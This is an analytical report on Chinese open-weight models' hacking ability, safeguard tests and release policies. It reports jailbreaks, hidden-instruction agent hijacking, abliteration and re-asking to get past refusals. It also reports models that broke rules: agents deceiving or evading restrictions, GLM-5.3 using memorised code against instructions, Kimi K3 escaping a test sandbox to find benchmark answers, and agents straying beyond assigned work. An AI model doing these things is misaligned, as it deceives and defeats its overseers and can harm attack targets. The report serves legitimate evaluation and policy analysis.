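| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | Hacking | — | About 4 months |
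| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | — | 6 to 7 months |

These figures describe the models as published, and later training can make them more capable. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, so its gains in hacking ability started from weights that anyone could download since June. Another group would have needed Z.ai's data, skill and computing power to do the same, which rules out most attackers but not all.

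### Refusals, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, testers using a common jailbreaking technique got DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, to respond to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, an attack that uses hidden instructions. Meta later tried the same kind of attack on Muse Glimmer. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, the hijacked R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

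GLM-5.2 did better, though its results were mixed. CAISI sent it 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most. The testers then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and even the most effective one tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. An automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more tries against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

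The same model never refused to help with exploit development in CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, each up to 300 messages long. The tasks had no stated criminal purpose, and a security engineer might have set them. A model can refuse requests that sound criminal and still comply with ones that sound professional. This probably explains why GLM-5.2 looks worse in the SaferAI tests reported by The Next Web than in CAISI's. It refused nothing in the SaferAI tests.

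Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint British and American test. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, mostly ones that involved taking apart compiled software, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

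Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time using simple methods. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers also used "abliteration", which edits a model's weights to suppress refusals, to make an altered copy of GLM-5.3. The copy refused less and could still do most ordinary tasks. Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, ran this tampering evaluation after the release. No Chinese developer in the 2025 survey of model documentation had reported one of this kind.

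### Why these tests can't rank countries

CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who had downloaded the weights would. It tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus with the filters their developers apply for the public. That is a reasonable comparison for a business choosing between a hosted American model and a Chinese one run on its own machines. It is much weaker evidence about how Chinese and American developers differ, because an American open-weight model would also lose its developer's filters once downloaded.

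In its tests of ability, by contrast, CAISI used American models with those filters turned off. One set of charts therefore shows closed models at their strongest and another shows them at their most cautious, but no ordinary customer can get both at once. A criminal might find GLM-5.2 more useful than a stronger closed model that refuses to help, as Opus 4.7 did when SaferAI tested it. An open model that is four months behind in ability can therefore be at least as useful to an attacker who can't get past the closed model's safeguards.

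CAISI acknowledges that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. It did not test any models with their refusals removed, so its compliance figures are a minimum. GLM-5.2's improvement over other Chinese models mostly affects people who use it through an ordinary chat window and businesses whose agents might read a malicious email.

The 2025 evaluation came closest to a like-for-like comparison because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight. CAISI's announcement gives only a combined figure of 8 percent for the American models. If CAISI averaged the four equally, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 percent of the requests, and it reached that maximum only if the three closed models complied with none. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent, so on that assumption gpt-oss was much harder to jailbreak, at least until someone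 altered its weights.

The later evaluations are less useful for this purpose. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 also covered DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but no American open model. None of these evaluations compares Chinese and American open models of similar strength after removing refusals from both. Meta's Muse Spark Open would now be suitable for that comparison, since it is close in size to GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

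CAISI evaluates frontier models from China because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the 2025 results as showing why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". There is little sign that politics has distorted the scores. CAISI published favourable findings about GLM-5.2, and UK AISI found a similar lag using different tasks. Politics probably has more influence on which models CAISI examines. An agency that examined American open models as closely might find similar faults in them.

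Chinese models also differ widely from one another. In 2025 tests, R1-0528 was far easier to hijack than American models, but in 2026 tests no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. The tests were not identical, but a difference that large suggests the developer and the date matter as well as the country.

Evidence about models that misbehave on their own has the same weakness, because studies of Chinese models alone can't show whether those models misbehave more often than others. The Straits Times reports that Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control independently, as agents at American companies had.

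### The cost of running a very large model

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people have the hardware to run it. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes in a compressed form that stores each number less precisely. ITHome concludes that running even the compressed version on a single machine with consumer graphics cards is impractical. The model uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at each step, which reduces computation, but the machine must still keep the rest available. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed weights alone would fill about ten of them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity.

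The cost of hardware probably stops most lone criminals from running the largest models in private, though a government or a rich criminal group can buy or rent the machines. Attackers with less money can pay a company that hosts the model, but a company that monitors requests might catch them and close their accounts.

Cheaper models make attacks more affordable. The $20.40 Chrome attack used the Flash version of GLM-5.3. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was also weaker at attacking, performing worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its low price lets an attacker pay for many failed runs.

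### Misuse and defence so far

Nine days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint, who said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Some had got it to explain how to bypass its own limits. Travis Lanham of Armadin, another security firm, warned that it could help intruders move through a network as skilled humans do. These reports describe discussions and possible harms, and none of the evaluators describes a real attack that depended on an open-weight model.

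The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance. OpenAI or Anthropic can find misuse in its own records and publish it, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on a private machine. A count of known incidents will therefore make closed models look worse, relative to open-weight models, than they are. The Hugging Face break-in became one of the best-documented AI attacks of 2026 partly because the agents belonged to a company that could investigate them.

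Webster adds that an attacker needs more than a dangerous model. He points out that skilled security experts with Anthropic's computing power found the flaws that made Mythos famous. An open release makes the most difference to people who have the skill, the computers and the motive but have lacked a good enough model. He isn't sure how many such people there are.

Defenders have used the same models with some success. Metz reported in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month HackerOne contest, in which teams looked for flaws in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. In November the Israeli security company A Security compared two Chinese open models with five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI on web applications built for the test, so that no model could have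 seen them before. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best result, finding 93 percent of the planted flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run.

The costs were further apart, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw for DeepSeek's model and $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. These figures leave out some of the cost of a full scan. DeepSeek's model also strayed outside its assigned work more often than the others, which would worry a defender more than an attacker. A Security did not test a Claude model.

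The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Semgrep, a company that makes tools for finding flaws in code, tested how well AI systems spot a common fault that lets one user of a website open another user's records. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool at 37 and 28, but Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored between 53 and 61. A defender or attacker with good tools and a modest model may therefore do better than one with only the best model.

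The benefit of open weights to defenders, like the risk, should be judged by what they add to what is already available. Fasano and colleagues report that selected organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those defenders didn't need open weights. Publishing weights mainly benefits people whom closed developers leave out or refuse to help, and those who can't afford closed models.

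### How much risk the releases add

A single developer's release can add little risk, because another release soon follows. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking from June 16, 2026, until Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed, attackers would have waited about six weeks for a stronger open-weight model. GLM-5.3 made a bigger difference. It produced complete exploits in 12 percent of attempts on ExploitBench, where K3 had produced none, although different testers ran the two trials.

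The Chinese releases look more significant when taken together. Without them, the strongest open-weight models that summer would have been American ones such as gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, which were probably much weaker at hacking. Meta did not publish Muse Spark Open until October. Chinese developers therefore gave attackers capable, unmonitored models months earlier than American developers would have. This was because their models were stronger, and an American company that published an equally strong model at the same time would have had the same effect.

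Some attackers can also use closed services. Anthropic's safeguards held against the simple attacks that defeated GLM-5.3, but an attacker needs only one service whose safeguards fail, and FAR.AI's jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that such services exist. Open weights give less additional help to people who know how to use those jailbreaks, but they still give some, because closed developers can fix the flaws that the jailbreaks exploit.

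Cyber risk has therefore probably risen since mid-2026, especially for organisations that are slow to fix known flaws. I would not estimate by how much, because nobody has measured how many attackers these models have helped.

Biology could be a worse danger than hacking, and there is less evidence about it. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking tests. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. Moonshot's own table, reported by ITHome, shows almost no lag for open models on BioMysteryBench, a general biology benchmark that does not test weapons work. K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 79.6, against 78.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 81.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. None of these testers has measured whether a copy of an open model with its refusals removed would help a novice in a real laboratory.

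## How release decisions changed when models became capable at hacking

In the second half of 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI each changed a release because the model had become good at hacking. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and OpenAI limited who could use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Both Chinese companies still published their weights on schedule. Outside testers found weak safeguards in the published GLM-5.3, and by Moonshot's own figures, removing the hacking material reduced K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking ability over K3 by only about a sixth.

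### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The company made it by giving GLM-5.2 more post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text practises tasks and earns rewards for completing them. Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training.

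Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company must have expected some improvement. It seems to have underestimated how much the model would also learn about exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, the score rose from 77.2 percent for GLM-5.2 to 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym, and GLM-5.3 solved 130. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293, so the best closed models were still well ahead in Z.ai's own table.

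Z.ai then opened access in stages:

1. On August 14 it let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments.
2. The same day it launched a website disclosing flaws that its GLM models had found, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.
3. It widened access through its own paid services.
4. On August 28 it published the weights.

On the day of the announcement, the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. It defended publication as a way to equip defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield".

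### What the two weeks changed

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights only a few days longer than the 11 days Moonshot took for Kimi K3 and the nine Alibaba took for Qwen3.8-Max. It sold access to the model through subscriptions and its API in the meantime, so it lost little by waiting. It had also announced the length of the delay at the start, which is hard to reconcile with a test that could have ended in a decision not to publish.

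Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing the model files. It said it would use that time for safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The model card includes benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no safety results and no comparison of the model before and after hardening. Readers therefore can't tell from the card whether the released model differs from the one Z.ai announced.

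The best evidence comes from tests of the published version. Pogorelec reports that Irregular used the official files and that the model refused none of its attack tasks. Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards with simple methods most of the time. If the hardening was the usual kind, more training to refuse malicious requests, it did not hold up in either test. It may still have worked on cruder requests. GLM-5.2 had refused most of the openly criminal requests CAISI sent it but helped with the professional-sounding ones, and its successor could easily behave the same way.

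Z.ai's card does not name the security partners or give their findings. The checks that the public can read came after August 28, too late to affect the release, from Anthropic and CAISI in September and Irregular in October. Irregular caught GLM-5.3 using memorised code against instructions. It also tested whether the model could find flaws planted in open-source code, and memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs the researchers examined. Z.ai's partners either missed the rule-breaking or did not think it serious enough to stop the release. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to Business Standard's *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. In the same story, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called for more safety testing in China's AI industry and expected its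 leading laboratories to take corrective measures.

Irregular's finding also casts doubt on Z.ai's CyberGym score. Z.ai had removed the projects' version history and blocked most websites so that the model could not look up the answers, but these steps would not stop it from recalling any answers it had already memorised.

The delay probably did more for defenders than for the model. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Axios reports that some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software, and that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 as high or critical. These are the company's own figures, but if they are roughly right, maintainers of important software learned about flaws that GLM-5.3's future users might otherwise have found first. Two weeks is a short time to fix them. Security researchers commonly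 give a software maker about 90 days before publishing a flaw, and many organisations take longer than that to install the fix.

The hold also seems not to have covered GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while the main model's weights were still pending, reports that Z.ai had already released Flash's weights under the permissive MIT licence. Flash has 320 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the full model, and is cheaper to run. Anthropic's researchers later used it to build a working Chrome attack for $20.40. A developer that delays its strongest model because of hacking should at least explain why it can release a smaller model from the same family first.

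Z.ai did add one lasting condition to the full model. Its licence requires certain companies that sell access to GLM-5.3 to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue is above a set threshold, IlSoftware.it reports. The condition is useful because large hosts are the only users who can monitor requests. Moonshot's and Alibaba's licences also have special terms for these companies, but for commercial reasons. These terms don't restrict people who run the models privately, and many copies of GLM-5.3 are already in circulation. Its Hugging Face page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions that are easier to run.

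### Kimi K3.1 Pro: less hacking material in training

Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro on October 23. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, across hundreds of kinds of task. The company promised the weights by November 4 and published them that day. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei had announced support for running the model on its AI chips.

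As Moonshot increased post-training, it saw its model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws, much as Z.ai had with its own. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security exercises among the model's practice tasks and to security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first training and the later practice on tasks. For the version it meant to publish, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

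It then measured the difference with an in-house test. Each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel or Node.js, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts per task to achieve arbitrary code execution. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

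| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent on a 21-task test |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cut | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is an inference. The smallest test that could produce all four scores has 21 tasks. If the test is that size, the model solved two fewer tasks because of the cut.

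More post-training raised the number of tasks K3 solved from seven to 19, and the cut then lowered it by two, a sixth of the 12-task gain. The published model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

The two-task difference could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good and the tasks were independent trials, the uncut version would come out ahead by two or more tasks about one time in four. The cut may still have had an effect, and a longer test might show it clearly, but the drop from 90.5 to 81.0 looks more precise than it is. The comparison with DeepSeek rests on a single task.

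The result may also understate how much harder the cut made the tasks for the model, because a model that gets three attempts can become less reliable on each one and still solve nearly as many tasks. But an attacker can usually keep trying too, so the three-attempt score is closer to what matters.

The company produced all of these numbers itself, using a test that outsiders can't run. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* noted at launch that nobody had independently verified them. Moonshot had allowed more scrutiny of K3, whose hacking skills CAISI and UK AISI assessed before its weights were released.

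### What removing the data can and cannot do

Tse and colleagues rank filtering training data among the most durable protections for open weights, because removing a model's refusals cannot give it a skill it never learned. Moonshot's cut is a weaker example than the ones they have in mind.

Moonshot started from K3 and removed computer security material only from the later training, so the new model could still draw on whatever K3's original training had included on the subject. K3's weights have been public since July. A team with enough skill and computing power could train either K3 or the model built from it further on security tasks, and GLM-5.3 shows how far such training can take a model that is already good at coding.

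Hacking is also hard to separate from programming. To exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how memory is laid out, write a program and fix it when it fails. Moonshot kept these skills because customers pay for them, and by its own figures the model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Removing more would probably have made the model worse at ordinary work. Biology is easier to separate, since a coding assistant can do its job without knowing how to make a virus more transmissible. But OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had found that halving some biology data made no substantial difference.

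A user can also make up for some of what the model was not taught by giving it a textbook or a published exploit.

Cutting the material may still make the model less dependable for attackers who cannot retrain it, and most can't. The cut is more useful as a controlled experiment. Moonshot trained one version with the material and another without, and published both scores, even though the version without it still solved four tasks in five. Maier suggests that other developers, open and closed, could report the same comparison. If several did, outsiders could learn which kinds of data matter most for hacking and how much general ability models lose without them.

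Moonshot also says it wants to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reports. The company argues that K3.1 Pro meets this rule because it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The rule limits how early an open model may reach a given level of ability without capping that level, which rises each time OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model. The comparison also treats hosted models as though everyone already had them, but a closed model whose best hacking skills are open only to registered organisations gives most criminals much less help than a downloadable model of the same ability.

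Moonshot, by contrast, argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that capability ought to spread gradually. Gradual spread helps if defenders use the months it gives them, but the rule does nothing to ensure that they do.

Safety was probably not the company's only motive. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, and in July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Constantin notes that K3 had also drawn criticism in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Removing hacking data might make such an escape slightly harder, but it does not address the model's tendency to attempt one.

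### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Z.ai's staged release became an example in the framework that the company published with Concordia AI in November 2026. The framework applies only to open models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the frontier. It adapts an earlier one, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that took for granted that a developer could restrict access, monitor use and withdraw a model. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge an open release on four dimensions:

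- **Deployment environment** is where, and under what rules, people will run the model. The developer of an open model cannot know this, so it has to allow for the worst settings as well as the best.
- **Threat source** is who or what might cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to the developer itself.
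- **Enabling capability** is the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by training them further. For a closed model, the developer may judge the service as customers receive it.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cybersecurity or DNA suppliers that screen their orders.

The first three factors make up the exposure, and the fourth is how much exposure a society can absorb. A model is too dangerous to publish when the exposure exceeds that limit. A model that is too dangerous this year could therefore be acceptable in three years, once defences have improved.

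Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones. A model that can carry out part of a network attack might stay below the threshold as a hosted service, because the operator can spot abuse and close accounts, but exceed it as a download. They give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, and recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions.

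The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it publishes the weights, provided the risk is broadly acceptable even from copies whose safeguards others have removed. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with added protection, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the developer decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The red lines come from the earlier framework.

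This becomes difficult in the yellow zone. A staged release that ends in publication leaves the model with no restrictions, so it is justified only if, during the stages, testers find a fault and the developer fixes it, defenders repair their systems, or the evidence shows that the first rating was too pessimistic. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. They do not say what those evaluations found or which zone the model belonged in.

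A related problem is that the framework refers to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but a model on Hugging Face reaches every country at once. A bank in Singapore and a rural hospital with no security staff receive it on the same day. If the developer judges the risk acceptable based on average resilience, the hospital bears more risk than the developer accounted for.

The framework is also inconsistent about how much testing to require. It sets a lower danger threshold for open models, but it scales testing to how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models that exceed the frontier get outside audits and the most intensive tests, those level with it get standard tests and shared guidance, and those well below it get lighter treatment. Outside testers have so far placed Chinese open models some months behind the frontier, so a developer could argue that nearly all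 of them fall into the lighter categories. But a model four months behind can already be dangerous, which is why the framework sets a lower threshold for open models.

The framework's recommendations are voluntary, and it gives nobody outside the company the power to block a release. It leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm. It also omits loss of control from the risks it examines, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. Irregular's report on instruction-breaking is the kind of evidence that might lead to adding loss of control.

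Even so, Z.ai can be held to one specific passage in the framework it helped write. Tse and colleagues say developers should treat worst-case tampering evaluations as a necessary step before publishing weights. The GLM-5.3 model card, which Z.ai published before the framework, reports no such test. If Z.ai also releases its next flagship without reporting one, the framework will not have changed much at the company.

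### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had been preparing for this situation since 2025. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to company figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The company warned that later models might reach the High level for hacking, at which a model can help with complex intrusions or with exploits for flaws nobody has yet reported. It planned closer monitoring, outside testing and a trusted access programme that would let approved users do security work restricted on the ordinary service.

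OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic also reserves its most capable hacking models for registered organisations.

OpenAI and Z.ai both began by giving access to a small group of trusted security partners. OpenAI can keep its group small for as long as it wants, add customers one at a time, and remove any who misuse the model. Z.ai gave up that control after two weeks. OpenAI also did not have to weaken its model, because it controls who may use the dangerous capabilities, whereas Moonshot could only change the model everyone would receive.

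OpenAI's approach also has drawbacks. Legitimate defenders without approval are refused help, as Hugging Face was in July while OpenAI's own agents were attacking it. Those agents were running in an OpenAI evaluation, where the rules for customers offered no protection. Limits on access therefore cover what customers do, but not what happens while the developer is still building and testing the model.

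### Meta and Google

Meta and Google have not yet had to make the decision Z.ai faced. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Google's Gemma 4 31B are small models published alongside much stronger closed flagships, and both are probably much weaker than GLM-5.3 at hacking.

Meta and Google checked for hacking ability less thoroughly than their size might suggest. Meta gave Glimmer the same hacking rating as Muse Spark 1.0 without testing Glimmer separately, and Google's documentation for Gemma 3 had only a few sentences on filtering training data. Neither company's record shows what it would do if a small model turned out to be unexpectedly good at exploits, which GLM-5.3-Flash suggests is possible.

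Muse Spark Open is the closest American parallel. Meta waited 66 days and gave the downloadable version extra safety training, which is more preparation than Z.ai seems to have done in its two weeks. But neither company's record includes a tampering evaluation, the only test that could show whether safety training survives a determined user.

Staging open releases has American supporters too. Tse and colleagues draw on *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by Thinking Machines Lab.

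### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek had about as much reason for caution as Z.ai or Moonshot. In Z.ai's table, the August 13 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3 percent on CyberGym, just over a point below GLM-5.3. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved more tasks than the K3.1 Pro that Moonshot published. Neither competitor has an obvious reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's strength, although Moonshot benefits from showing that a stronger open model already exists.

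Reports on the GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro releases don't mention DeepSeek delaying a release, limiting access to vetted users or cutting data. The company may have done more than it has announced, so this is weaker evidence than a statement from it would be. But DeepSeek's documentation for R1 in 2025 mentioned none of the five safeguards for open weights that Casper and colleagues looked for, which gives little reason to assume it did more.

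If the benchmark scores are right, Alibaba had less reason to hold back Qwen3.8-Max, which was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. It scored 78.5 percent on CyberGym, but in Z.ai's table it solved only 26 of the 869 ExploitGym tasks with a six-hour limit, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3 and 70 for Kimi K3. Alibaba could have used the nine days before it released the weights to test the model or to sell it, and the delay alone is not evidence for either.

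DeepSeek's apparent inaction limits what Moonshot's cut could achieve. An attacker who finds the published K3.1 Pro slightly less useful can download V4.1 Flash, which did better on Moonshot's own test. Similarly, Z.ai could delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but attackers could still use other available models. One developer's caution reduces the risk only if its model would have been the best one available to attackers. By late 2026, several Chinese developers' models were so close in capability that this was seldom true for long.

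## What the two governments require before weights are published

As of early December 2026, neither the Chinese nor the American government required developers to test a model for catastrophic misuse before publishing its weights, and companies in both countries still decided for themselves whether to publish. China has moved closer to regulating that decision. Since October 16, its developers have had to register certain advanced models before licensing them for use abroad, and the Commerce Ministry has proposed export bans on some AI hacking tools, though the same proposal would automatically approve open releases. The US government has restricted access to closed American models and discussed banning Chinese open ones, but it has no rule on what weights an American company may publish.

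### China's rules for AI services

China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, applies to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and carry out a security assessment. The measures do not cover companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

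Uploading weights to Hugging Face doesn't fit that description well, because the files go to a foreign website and whoever runs them provides the service. Most leading Chinese developers also run a chatbot at home, so the regulator still sees some version of their models, but it assesses a service with the developer's filters in place rather than the bare weights.

China's tests mainly cover political and social content. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set them out in February 2024. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95 percent. The list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement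 of others' rights. TC260 also advised providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological weapons, but it attached no test to that advice. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers such dangers in more detail but is voluntary.

A developer could therefore pass every required test and then publish a model that writes working exploits. Webster describes Chinese regulation as unusually well developed for services hosted in China, especially on censorship and monitoring. He doubts that political fears will lead Beijing to restrict open weights. Chinese platforms check users' identities, and a downloaded model keeps some of the political discipline it was trained to have, so officials probably feel they have the political risk under control.

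### Proposals to sort open models into tiers

Chinese legal scholars have been discussing separate rules for the strongest open models. In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court convened a roundtable at which Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three tiers. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe them as follows:

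- Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file it with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants a negative list of models that developers may not publish. It would cover weights that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Of all the Chinese proposals, this one addresses catastrophic risk most directly. It also needs a threshold, which Cheung and Wang's summary does not mention. Almost any good coding model can find some software flaws, so a literal reading would have blocked the release of GLM-5.3 and many weaker models.

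Neither proposal is law. Chen spoke as an academic at a court-organised event, and Huang published in a journal. But the idea has spread, and by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to ordinary readers.

Some people in the industry see little need for such requirements. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security. He argued that most people lack the computing power to run such models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. His argument is reasonable for rival states but weak for criminals, who may need only a cheap model such as GLM-5.3-Flash.

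In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and controlling AI's risks. Foreign commentators concentrated on open source. Webster points out that the second of Xi's four views on AI was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

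He also argues that Beijing could certainly stop a release, so officials cannot have seen DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. I am less sure, because no rule required the developers to give officials test results on hacking or biology. Some of these releases may have gone ahead because nobody in government had looked closely at them.

### From ministry meetings to an export draft

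China's Commerce Ministry had already spent a month meeting privately with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*, published in July. They discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who may invest in AI start-ups. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the ministry had asked companies about limiting foreign users' downloads of weights, according to Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026).

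The reported aim was to keep Western rivals from getting Chinese technology. Officials at the ministry's meetings were also worried about a dangerous American model, Anthropic's Mythos. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities feared that Washington might use it to find flaws in Chinese systems.

On October 16 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts for export. The draft adds 23 AI technologies, six of them for a ban and 17 for licensing, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). These are the items that bear most directly on open weights, as summarised in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

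| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
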